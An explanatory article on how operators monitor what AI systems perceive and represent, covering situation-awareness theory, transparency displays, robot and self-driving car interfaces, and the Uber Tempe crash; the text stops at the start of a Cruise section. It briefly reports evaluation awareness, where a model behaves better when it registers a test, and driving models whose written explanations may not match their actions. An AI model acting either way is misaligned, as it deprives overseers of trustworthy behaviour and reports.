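# Tools for seeing what an AI system perceives and how it represents its environment

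## What does a person need to know to monitor an AI system?

People who supervise AI systems use displays and analysis tools to learn what a system detects, what it treats as true and what it will probably do next. Examples include the boxes that a self-driving car's screen draws around pedestrians and the log of steps kept by a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other programs. Other methods turn the internal numbers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, into readable text. Some of this work belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which began studying the problem when automation entered aircraft cockpits. Much of the rest comes from interpretability research, which examines what happens inside trained AI models. An operator is the person who supervises a system while it works and can intervene. A monitor, usually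 a person but sometimes another program, watches the system for trouble.

A hypothetical example illustrates what a person needs to know to monitor an AI system. A robot is carrying a pallet along a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres per second. Twelve metres ahead, a worker is crouching behind a stack of boxes, with one shoulder and one arm visible. An operator at a desk is watching the robot's camera feed and can stop the robot by pressing a button.

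A person monitoring the robot needs to distinguish four things. The first is the scene itself, with the worker, the boxes and the aisle. The second is what the robot's sensors record: an image in which the worker's arm covers a small patch of pixels, and a set of distances to the nearest visible surfaces. Most of the worker's body appears in neither. The third is what the system takes the scene to be. Its software may have marked a person at that spot, or it may have treated the arm as part of the boxes and marked an obstacle that won't move. Researchers often call this the system's belief, meaning only that the system represents it as true and acts on it, not that the system is conscious. The fourth is what the robot does, which might be stopping, slowing down or carrying on.

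Errors can occur at every step, and they look the same to an operator at the desk. The robot keeps moving if the boxes block the camera's view, if the software mislabels an arm that the camera recorded, or if the software identifies a person correctly but then plans badly. The operator also cannot tell from the robot's motion alone why it behaves well. If it slows near the boxes, it may have detected the worker, or it may slow at every stack of boxes.

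A single setting can change the result of the middle steps. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a household robot that keeps an explicit map of objects and their locations. A detection program proposes objects in the camera image and gives each a confidence score. The system accepts an ordinary object at a score of 0.4 but a person at 0.1, because missing a person can have serious consequences. The lower threshold lets in more false alarms, so the system keeps a person only if a detection in the depth image overlaps the first by at least 30 percent. In the warehouse example, a crouching worker with a score of 0.3 would be mapped as a person under these settings if the depth detection overlapped enough, but would be left off the map if the threshold were 0.4 for everything.

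### Two pictures and the gap between them

The standard account of what an operator needs comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes her 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. In the warehouse, perception is noticing the arm, the boxes and the moving robot. Comprehension is understanding that the arm belongs to someone who is in the robot's path and may not have heard it. Projection is predicting that the robot will reach the boxes in eight seconds and that the worker could stand up before then. An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next, for example by noticing the arm but taking it for a jacket, or by recognising a person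 but wrongly assuming that the robot will stop.

Not everyone accepts the three levels. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) collects the objections in a review of 14 earlier reviews. One critic called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others argue that people do not move step by step from perception to projection, because their expectations guide where they look and what they find changes those expectations. A third group holds that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, tools and screens, and warns that investigators can use "lost situation awareness" to blame the operator. These are fair criticisms of the levels as a theory of how the mind works, but they matter less for designers, who mostly use the levels as a checklist of what an operator has to find out.

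Someone who supervises an AI system needs to understand both the world and how the system represents it. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, treat awareness of the AI's behaviour as one part of awareness of the whole situation. An operator can lack this part while knowing everything else. For example, an operator who can see a worker clearly but has no idea whether the robot has detected a person there does not know whether to intervene.

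Comparing the camera feed with the robot's map lets an operator catch an error before the robot acts on it. If the feed shows an arm and the map shows only boxes, something is wrong, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the operator or the robot is mistaken. The National Academies point out that people and AI systems use very different sensors and interpret information differently. The robot's depth sensor, for example, might detect a figure in a corner that looks black on the operator's screen.

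The operator and the robot can also both be wrong without any mismatch appearing. If the operator can see the aisle only through the robot's own camera, anything that blocks the camera blinds them both, and the operator has no separate view to compare with the robot's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a related argument about software agents. It argues that keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop", and that most current agents instead present their own processing on their own terms.

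Kolb and colleagues measure such gaps in the opposite case, where a robot estimates what a person knows. In their main test, someone comes home to find most of the household's objects moved, and the robot follows them and tracks which objects they have seen. To compare two maps, the researchers pair each object in one with an object of the same class in the other, choose the pairing with the smallest total distance, and add up the distances over all classes. When this sum is divided by the number of objects, a score of 1 means that objects are on average a metre from where they should be. The same calculation gives the robot's error about the house, the person's error about the house, and the robot's error about what the person knows. The method suits misplaced objects better than missing ones, such as the person absent from the warehouse robot's map, because Kolb and colleagues give their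 robot a complete starting map and notify it of every addition or removal.

### Seeing into a system

Transparency has two nearly opposite meanings in this field, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". A remote-controlled robot is transparent in the seeing-through sense when fast links, good feedback and an immersive display let its operator forget the robot and work as if present at the distant site. Seeing-into transparency makes the machine conspicuous, so that a person can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. For example, outlines drawn over a warehouse robot's camera feed show the operator what the robot has detected, whereas a clean feed shows only the warehouse. Work on supervising AI systems generally uses transparency in the seeing-into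 sense.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents the best-known model of what such an interface should disclose. The model, known as SAT, was developed at the US Army Research Laboratory and applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the machine.

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The warehouse display would show the robot's position, its destination and its plan to continue straight on.
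- **Level 2** covers the reasoning behind the plan and the constraints that the agent took into account. Here that might be "aisle clear on the left, obstacle stationary, delivery due in four minutes".
- **Level 3** covers projected outcomes, their likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those projections. The display might show the robot passing the boxes in eight seconds with half a metre to spare, and how sure the forecast is.

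Each level builds on the one before in Endsley's theory, but the levels in SAT are separate kinds of information, and an operator can sometimes do without one. Chen and colleagues give the example of an urgent decision, for which the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. In the warehouse case, an operator who skipped Level 2 would miss the words "obstacle stationary", which are the clue that the robot has not registered a person.

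*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later paper by the model's developers, describes a display built to this plan for a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Level 1 showed the mule's location, goal and resources, and what it perceived of its surroundings and nearby soldiers. Level 2 added the main motive behind its current action, such as saving time. Level 3 added its predicted resource use and arrival time. A halo around an icon indicated uncertainty.

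Designers have to decide where to show uncertainty. SAT places it at level 3, with the forecasts, but the National Academies distinguish uncertainty in the data, in the system's classification of the data, in its projections and in the choice of action. For the crouching worker, uncertainty in the classification matters most. A display that showed uncertainty only in the robot's forecast could give a confident arrival time for a path past a worker it had mistaken for a box. The mule's halos marked the things it had perceived, which seems a better place to show uncertainty. The divisions between the other levels are also partly a matter of convention. Sanneman and Shah, for example, move an agent's goals from level 1 to level 2, arguing that goals explain actions.

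Chen and colleagues want operators' trust to match a system's reliability, so that operators accept its correct plans and override its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong plan is called misuse and stems from overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Overriding a correct plan is called disuse. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect more transparency to produce more trust. An operator who learns that a robot often misses crouching people, for example, should trust it less. Extra information also takes time to read, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes experiments so far on whether it helps as "promising but incomplete".

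Time limits what an operator can use. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which supports moment-to-moment awareness, from explainability, which gives the reasons for a past action or recommendation. An operator with eight seconds to respond doesn't have time to read a paragraph of reasons. A report after the shift that the robot tends to perceive limbs and nearby boxes as single objects could still be valuable, because it would change what the operator looks for the next day.

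With software agents, projection becomes the hardest level. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three difficulties. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes, so the full sequence isn't settled when the operator approves the task. It produces fluent text whose basis in evidence is hard to check. And updates, new tools or stored memories can change how the same agent behaves from one session to the next. The paper's argument is conceptual and not tested by experiment, but the last point also applies to the warehouse, where an overnight software update can make an operator's sense of what the robot will do out of date.

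### Measuring what the operator knows

Researchers mainly use two methods to test whether a display has given its user situation awareness. In Endsley's own, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, hide the displays and ask questions at all three levels. For a robot, they might ask where the nearest person is, whether that person is in the robot's path, and where the robot will be in ten seconds. They then score the answers against what was true in the simulation. Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three freezes per scenario, three to six minutes apart, each with about 10 to 15 questions and lasting no more than two minutes.

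SAGAT has the strongest record of any such measure. Across 152 studies, it detected a difference in awareness where theory predicted one 85.5 percent of the time, rising to 94 percent in the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. All the favourable evidence on its validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, as Moens and colleagues point out, though those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many teams.

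Experts write new SAGAT questions for each task, so the method can miss anything they don't think to ask about. A warehouse test that asked only about people and pallets would not measure what the operator understood about the robot. Sanneman and Shah propose a version that asks specifically about the AI's behaviour, for example whether the robot has detected the person behind the boxes. SAGAT also misses what happens between freezes, and its questions may prompt operators to notice things they would otherwise have missed. Researchers also can't freeze a working warehouse. They can question operators while the work continues, as a method called SPAM does, but in 6 of 15 studies that checked, this hurt performance or raised workload.

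The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is far easier to run. After the task, operators rate their own awareness on a numerical scale. But an operator in the warehouse who never noticed the worker has no reason to give a low rating. Most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation between them. In one study, higher SART scores were associated with less accurate answers and more confidence in those answers. People also tend to rate their awareness higher when the task went well, regardless of how aware they actually were. Because operators give ratings only once, at the end, the ratings cannot show when awareness slipped.

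*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 36 participants who supervised software agents on several tasks. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Self-ratings are still useful for measuring confidence. Moens and colleagues note that people need to judge their own awareness accurately to monitor well. A researcher who collects both self-ratings and SAGAT answers can find the operators who are confident but wrong.

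### Where a system keeps its picture of the world

A display can show a system's world model, its internal picture of its environment, only if the system stores it in a form that can be displayed. Some world models are built in. Engineers decide in advance that the robot will keep a list of objects, each with a class and a location, and the software fills in the list. Kolb and colleagues use a map of this kind. To see which objects the robot has recorded in the room, a person can print the list or draw it on a screen.

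Other world models form inside a neural network during training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, until the outputs are good enough. The network's first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes a new list from it. In a simple network, each entry in the new list is a weighted sum of the old entries plus a constant, put through a basic rule such as "replace anything below zero with zero". In symbols, the layer turns x into f(Wx + b), where x is the old list, W holds the weights, b holds the constants and f is the rule. Each later layer does the same to the list it receives, until the last layer produces the output. The lists between the input and the output are called activations. They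 change with every image, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Suppose the warehouse robot ran on a network trained to steer directly from camera images. The network would have no entry labelled "person". If it represented the crouching worker at all, it would do so as a pattern across many activations, in a form no engineer chose. It might instead respond to orange safety vests and have no representation of people, and on most days nobody would notice. To find out what the network represents, researchers need a readout, a method that turns activations into something a person can inspect.

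Many systems mix the two kinds. Kolb and colleagues' map is built in, but the detection program that fills it is a neural network, and the map keeps only that program's conclusions. A worker who scored 0.08, below the detection threshold, does not appear on the map, which looks the same as it would for an empty aisle. Even an accurate display of a built-in model can therefore fail to show the operator how close the system came to detecting someone.

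A learned picture may also include the system itself, and the terms for this are easy to confuse. Situation awareness, as Endsley defined it, is something the operator has. A model's *situational* awareness is what it represents about its own circumstances, for instance that it is a chatbot or that it is running in a test. The National Academies use "AI self-awareness" for a similar idea, a system's ability to track its own performance and limits, which does not imply consciousness. More self-awareness of this kind can help the operator, since a robot that detects its own fogged lens can slow down and call for a person. But it can also mislead the operator, because a model that represents its situation as a test (evaluation awareness) may behave better during the test than afterwards.

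## How do displays show what a robot or self-driving car perceives?

A robot with a built-in world model processes its sensor data in stages, and engineers can display the result of each stage. Sensors record the surroundings. Detection software picks out objects, tracking software follows them from moment to moment, and prediction software estimates where they will go next. Planning software then chooses the robot's path. A mistake at one stage usually carries forward to later stages.

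### From sensor data to a planned path

Waymo's robotaxis carry three kinds of sensor. According to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the 3D shape of the surroundings, cameras pick up the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. A screen can show this data almost raw, as video or as a point cloud, in which each dot marks a spot where a lidar's laser hit a surface. Raw views help people find a blocked lens or a blind corner, but they don't show whether the software detected anything. In the warehouse, the point cloud would contain a few dots from the crouching worker's arm whether or not the robot had detected a person.

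Detection usually produces a box around each detected object, drawn on the image or in 3D, with a label such as "person" and sometimes a confidence score. The boxes show an operator what the software detected and how it classified each object. A box labelled "pallet" around the worker indicates a different fault from no box at all. Objects that score below the detection threshold get no box, just as they got no entry on Kolb and colleagues' household map.

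Tracking software links the boxes over time by matching a person in one image to the same person in the next. It assigns the person an identity number and calculates speed from the change in position. A display can show the number and draw an arrow for the speed. If the number beside a pedestrian keeps changing, the software is repeatedly losing track of the pedestrian and starting a new track, with no history from which to estimate speed.

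Predictions appear as lines or fans ahead of each moving object, and the plan appears as a ribbon ahead of the vehicle. They let an operator compare what the system predicts for the next few seconds with what they expect themselves. If no line or fan extends from the boxes in the aisle, the robot has predicted no movement there. The plan is harder to interpret by itself. A ribbon that passes close to the boxes could mean that the robot missed the worker, or that it detected the worker and its planner treated half a metre as enough room. The operator needs the earlier drawings to tell which.

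### What a threshold hides

Detection software finds only the kinds of objects that engineers trained it to find, so many robots also keep an occupancy grid. The grid divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains an object of any kind.

Suppose one cell covers the spot where the worker is crouching. Before any measurement, the probability is 0.5. The sensor reports a "hit" with probability 0.8 if the cell is occupied and 0.2 if it is free. Otherwise it reports a "miss". The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the cell is occupied divided by the probability that it is free. By Bayes' rule, a hit multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). Here is what happens on a display that draws only cells above 0.9:

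| Reading | Odds | Probability | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 0.50 | Blank |
| Hit | 4 | 0.80 | Blank |
| Hit | 16 | 0.94 | Obstacle |
| Miss | 4 | 0.80 | Blank |

After the miss, the screen shows clear floor, although the probability that something is there is still 0.8. An operator who saw the mark appear and vanish would probably assume it was a glitch. The planner may also use a different threshold, such as 0.6, and the robot would then brake for an obstacle that the screen doesn't show.

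Lowering the drawing threshold puts more false marks on the display. With this sensor, a first sweep over 1,000 free cells produces about 200 false hits, and a display that drew everything above 0.5 would draw them all. After two sweeps, a display with a threshold of 0.9 would draw only the free cells hit both times, about 40 of them. Designers can avoid choosing a single threshold by shading each cell according to its probability, or by using two thresholds, so that a cell appears above 0.9 and disappears only below 0.5. The worker's cell would then stay on the display after the miss, but a false mark at 0.94 would take three misses in a row to clear.

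In a shaded grid, a probability of 0.5 can mean either that the sensor never measured the cell or that one hit and one miss cancelled out. Foxglove's *3D panel*, the documentation for part of a robot-data viewer, describes grids that avoid this ambiguity by using values from 0 to 100 for measured cells and −1 for unknown ones, which an engineer can show in a separate colour. But in the custom colour scheme, according to the documentation, cells at exactly 100 are fully transparent. In the example, four straight hits bring the probability to 256/257, which rounds to 100 percent, so this colour scheme would hide the obstacle despite the strong evidence for it.

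The probabilities can also be wrong because the calculation treats every reading as independent evidence. A shiny patch of floor that caused one false hit would probably cause another, and the grid would then give a 0.94 probability that an empty cell is occupied. A better display can't correct this, because it has only the system's own estimate to show.

A system can be uncertain about a tracked object in several ways at once. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) collects prototypes from US military research, including displays of uncertainty in an object's position, in the quality of its track and in its identity. The warehouse robot might know the worker's position to within ten centimetres and still rate "person" barely more likely than "box". A designer could show the uncertainty in position with a small ring on the floor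 and the uncertainty in identity with a percentage beside the label. Cha and colleagues stress that designers have to choose what to disclose and also present it so that operators can absorb it quickly.

### Tools for engineers

Engineers debugging robots have much fuller displays than most operators. One standard tool is RViz, the 3D viewer for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework for robot software. ROS's *RViz User Guide* lists separate displays for camera images, laser scans, point clouds, maps, planned paths and more, which an engineer can layer in one scene to help locate a fault. For example, if the point cloud has dots where the map is empty, the sensor detected something that the mapping software left out.

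A wrong setting can make the display misleading even when the robot's map is correct. RViz positions everything relative to a "fixed frame", a coordinate system that should stay still relative to the world. If an engineer mistakenly sets it to the robot's base, RViz shows every object the robot has ever detected in front of the robot, at the same relative position as when the robot first detected it.

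Foxglove can connect to a running robot or replay a recording. The ROS documentation recommends it for recordings because replay doesn't require ROS to be running. It also describes panels for video, logs, diagnostics, raw messages and plots of any number over time. In the grid example, an engineer could stop the recording where the cell went blank and read the stored value of 80. Foxglove also places objects by the time the data refers to, which may be earlier than the time the message arrived. This brings the scene closer to the information the robot had at that moment.

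### Screens for passengers and drivers

Screens inside cars show much less. In *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a Google Design interview from the first months of Waymo's ride service in Arizona, Waymo design lead Ryan Powell described a screen meant to reassure passengers. It showed the car's planned path in green, other vehicles as flat blue rectangles, and buildings dimly in the background. It showed pedestrians and cyclists as actual lidar points, because riders liked to see those people's arms and legs moving.

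Waymo had tried lidar points for vehicles too. Lasers reflect only off the surfaces that face the car, so nearby traffic looked half-finished, and the designers worried that riders would doubt the technology. Waymo replaced the points with rectangles, which look tidier but hide this limit of the sensor. This does little harm to a passenger, who isn't supervising the car, but an operator would no longer see that the system had measured only one side of a truck.

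Text on the screen gives some of the reasons for the car's behaviour. Waymo (2019) describes a car that stops for longer than usual while its screen shows the message "yielding to pedestrians" alongside a "simplified view" of sensor activity. Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, has three screens. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), a lone rider gets full controls on the nearest screen while the other two may show only trip status or a media player, and a Calm Mode reduces trip information to a minimum. Riders can also talk to an assistant based on Google's Gemini, but it has no access to real-time driving data, so if a rider asks why the car has just braked, the assistant cannot base its answer on what the car detected.

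Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model 3 manual, the touchscreen shows the road and detected objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles. The display highlights the objects that the system is "actively controlling for", which helps the driver distinguish what the car has detected from what it is responding to.

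Tesla cautions that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account and may leave out camera data the system uses, so a cyclist missing from the screen may still be influencing the car. The manual doesn't describe any marking for how confident the system is. The display gives drivers information for what Endsley calls perception, but Tesla warns them against relying on projection, instructing them never to predict when the car will stop or continue at an intersection.

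Version 15 of the software, which reached early-access users in November 2026, shows more of what the car plans to do. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that its Reality View recreates the surrounding street in real time and shows where the car plans to turn or park. A floating arrow marks the roundabout exit the car will take. Drivers may find a realistic street easier to match to the view through the windscreen. But the software generates the scenery, and a more convincing picture may make it harder to tell what the cameras recorded from what the software filled in. Only user studies can show whether drivers catch more errors with such a screen.

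### When one network does the driving

An end-to-end driving system uses one neural network to turn camera images into driving actions, so it doesn't need a list of objects. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the head of Tesla's AI team, described such a network, which no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries. Thirty seconds of video and other data could amount to about two billion tokens, the small units into which the network divides its input. The network outputs roughly two tokens, for the next steering and acceleration.

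Tesla's earlier system had separate modules and was easier to debug. Elluswamy argued that the handover from perception to planning lost critical information, and that it was hard to pass uncertainty through the system. In one example, a car moved into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Engineers would struggle to write a rule that weighs driving through a puddle against the risk of entering an oncoming lane. A display that drew only vehicles and pedestrians would not show why the car swerved, because it would leave out the puddle.

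Engineers can recover a picture of the scene by training the driving network to describe it in auxiliary outputs, which the network produces alongside the driving actions. In a simple version, training reduces a combined error, E<sub>action</sub> + λE<sub>scene</sub>, where λ sets how much the scene description counts. Both errors affect the weights that the outputs share. Elluswamy's examples of auxiliary outputs include 3D occupancy, other objects, traffic lights, road boundaries and explanations in plain language. Tesla's network also produces a 3D reconstruction that engineers can rotate, for instance to check whether the car is keeping clear of an obstacle.

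This picture does not control the car. Elluswamy said that only the control actions matter in the car, and that everything else is auxiliary, though it can help the network learn to predict the right actions. An accurate picture of a pedestrian is good evidence that the network has information about the pedestrian, but weaker evidence that the steering depends on that information. The scene output might include a pedestrian the car doesn't respond to, or the car might brake for something the scene output leaves out. Researchers who train probes on a robot's activations face the same problem, because a probe can detect information that the robot's actions don't depend on.

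Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system in which a fast component turns sensor data into objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. A slower vision-language model, which processes images and text, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both feed a decoder that generates the car's trajectories. Waymo trains these parts together, end to end, but keeps the objects as an intermediate output that engineers can inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the fast component identified all of it.

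Waymo's objects bear more directly on the driving decision than Tesla's auxiliary picture, because they are part of the decoder's input. But a display of boxes leaves out whatever the embeddings add, which might include the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows predictions about other road users and the car's own driving actions as parallel outputs of the decoder, so the path a display draws for a cyclist may not be the one the car's plan allows for.

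Waymo also runs a separate AI-based layer on board that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if one risks a collision. A log of the rejected trajectories could show a supervisor when the main system proposed something unsafe.

### Written reasoning

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, write an explanation before they output a trajectory, for example that the car should slow down for a pedestrian near a crossing. A display could easily show this text to the operator, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that it may be a rationalisation with no causal link to the driving decision.

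Part of the difficulty comes from the explanations used for training. *UniUGP* (2025) used the car's real future trajectory and later images to build its dataset, so that the reasoning would be consistent with what happened. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, identifies the risk that explanations in such data cite later events the model cannot observe. Its dataset ties each explanation to one driving decision and includes only the factors behind that decision.

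*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its explanations from a rule-based planner. The planner produces a path and a record of its active constraints, candidate paths, safety checks and scores, which software converts into text. These explanations are accurate for the planner, but a network trained on them could learn to imitate the text and the path separately.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten driving models and three general-purpose ones could tell what matters in a street scene. They sorted visible things into active ones (such as a green light that lets the car proceed), dormant ones (such as a pedestrian waiting by the crossing) and distractors (such as a parked car). A typical question was whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. For some questions, they also compared the model's trajectory with a reference path for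 the altered scene.

The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four of the 13 scored below chance. Across models, accuracy on the questions had no statistical relationship with accuracy of the trajectories. When the scene was altered, most models either overreacted or kept the path they had predicted for the original. A comparison of so few models can't rule out that the text affects the path within an individual model, and the reference paths are synthetic. Still, if a model keeps the same path when its input indicates a red light, an operator has little reason to trust the explanation shown beside it.

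An operator may get no written explanation for a split-second manoeuvre, when one would be most useful, because generating it can take too long. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, and Elluswamy said that Tesla's network can reason at length when a situation calls for it but would be too slow if it always did so.

Researchers are also trying to make the text and the trajectory agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a training method that compares a model's confidence in its chosen trajectory with and without the explanation, and rewards the model if the explanation raises that confidence. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for agreement while the car is driving. The monitor has to translate between text that refers to things in the scene, such as "stop behind the truck", and a trajectory that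 is a list of coordinates. The text and the trajectory can agree and both be wrong, as they would in the warehouse if the text said "aisle clear" and the path ran into the crouching worker.

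## Why do monitors need situation awareness, and what do the rules demand?

Supervising Tesla's software from the driver's seat is much like watching the warehouse robot from a desk. In both jobs, a person with almost nothing to do must notice a rare failure, understand it and act within seconds. Since the 1940s, psychologists have had reasons to doubt that people can do this, and investigations of two self-driving car accidents show in detail how such supervision can fail. Lawmakers and defence officials have nonetheless made human oversight a central requirement for high-risk AI systems and for weapons.

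### Why watching automation is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew largely on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it isn't working properly, take over or call someone more experienced.

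Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and automation removes the practice. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators in process plants, Bainbridge noted, would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but the warehouse operator has eight seconds.

People also find it hard to keep watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this ability, called vigilance, in the 1940s because British radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot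 keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Colyer (2020), in *Ironies of automation*, recommends thinking about Bainbridge's conclusion before relying on a human driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

A supervisor can require operators to keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. When it can no longer compensate, the operator has to take over a process that is already in serious trouble.

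In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situation awareness, describes a related problem that she calls the automation conundrum: the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. Operators have good reason to trust a system that rarely fails, so they see little need to monitor it.

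Suppose, for example, that a system makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its operator catches 80, so 20 cause harm. Engineers then cut the errors to 10 a year, and the operator, who now encounters fewer than one a month, catches only 2. Harmful errors fall from 20 to 8, so the improvement was still worth making. But a company that kept assuming an 80 percent catch rate would expect only 2 harmful errors a year instead of 8.

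### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software labelled Herzberg as the car approached at about 44 mph.

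| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Standing still after each change, otherwise moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
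| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and its designers had not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough, the software assumed that the object was travelling along its lane. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg would have covered about six metres between the first detection and the moment the software recognised an emergency, and the predictions left out this movement even though the sensors had recorded it.

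Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve for no reason. The company relied on the safety driver to act during that second, but the car did not alert the driver until the delay ended, when it was about four metres from Herzberg. The driver took hold of the steering wheel just before the impact and braked just after.

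Street lights lit the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the driver was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before impact. According to an early NTSB report, the driver said in an interview soon after the crash that they had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface, a screen in the middle of the dashboard that safety drivers had to check for diagnostic messages. Investigators later concluded that a personal phone had distracted the driver, and Fortune (2019) reported that the driver was watching a video. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

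The driver's attention had lapsed sooner than the vigilance studies alone would predict, since the system had been driving for only about 19 minutes. The NTSB attributed the distraction to automation complacency, a drop in monitoring that comes from trusting a system that usually works. It also faulted Uber for doing too little to counter this complacency.

Whether a better display could have saved Herzberg depends mainly on how early it would have alerted the driver. Suppose the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The stopping distance in metres is 1.5*v* + *v*²/14, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, the car needs 57 metres to stop, so the alert would have to come at least 2.9 seconds before impact. An alert when the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too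 late for the driver to brake at all. An alert 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label "bicycle" first appeared, would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph.

The best early sign of trouble was the label, which had already changed three times by 3.9 seconds. A screen could have shown this, but a driver looking at a phone would have missed it, and studying the screen would have taken the driver's eyes off the road. A sound triggered by the third change would have left a second to spare. But it might also have gone off for every bush and signpost the software had trouble identifying, and drivers would then soon have learned to ignore it.

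Automatic braking seems a better remedy than any display. Fortune reports that Uber told investigators its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system while the experimental software was driving. According to the NTSB, when Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

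### San Francisco, 2023

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman on a crossing, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

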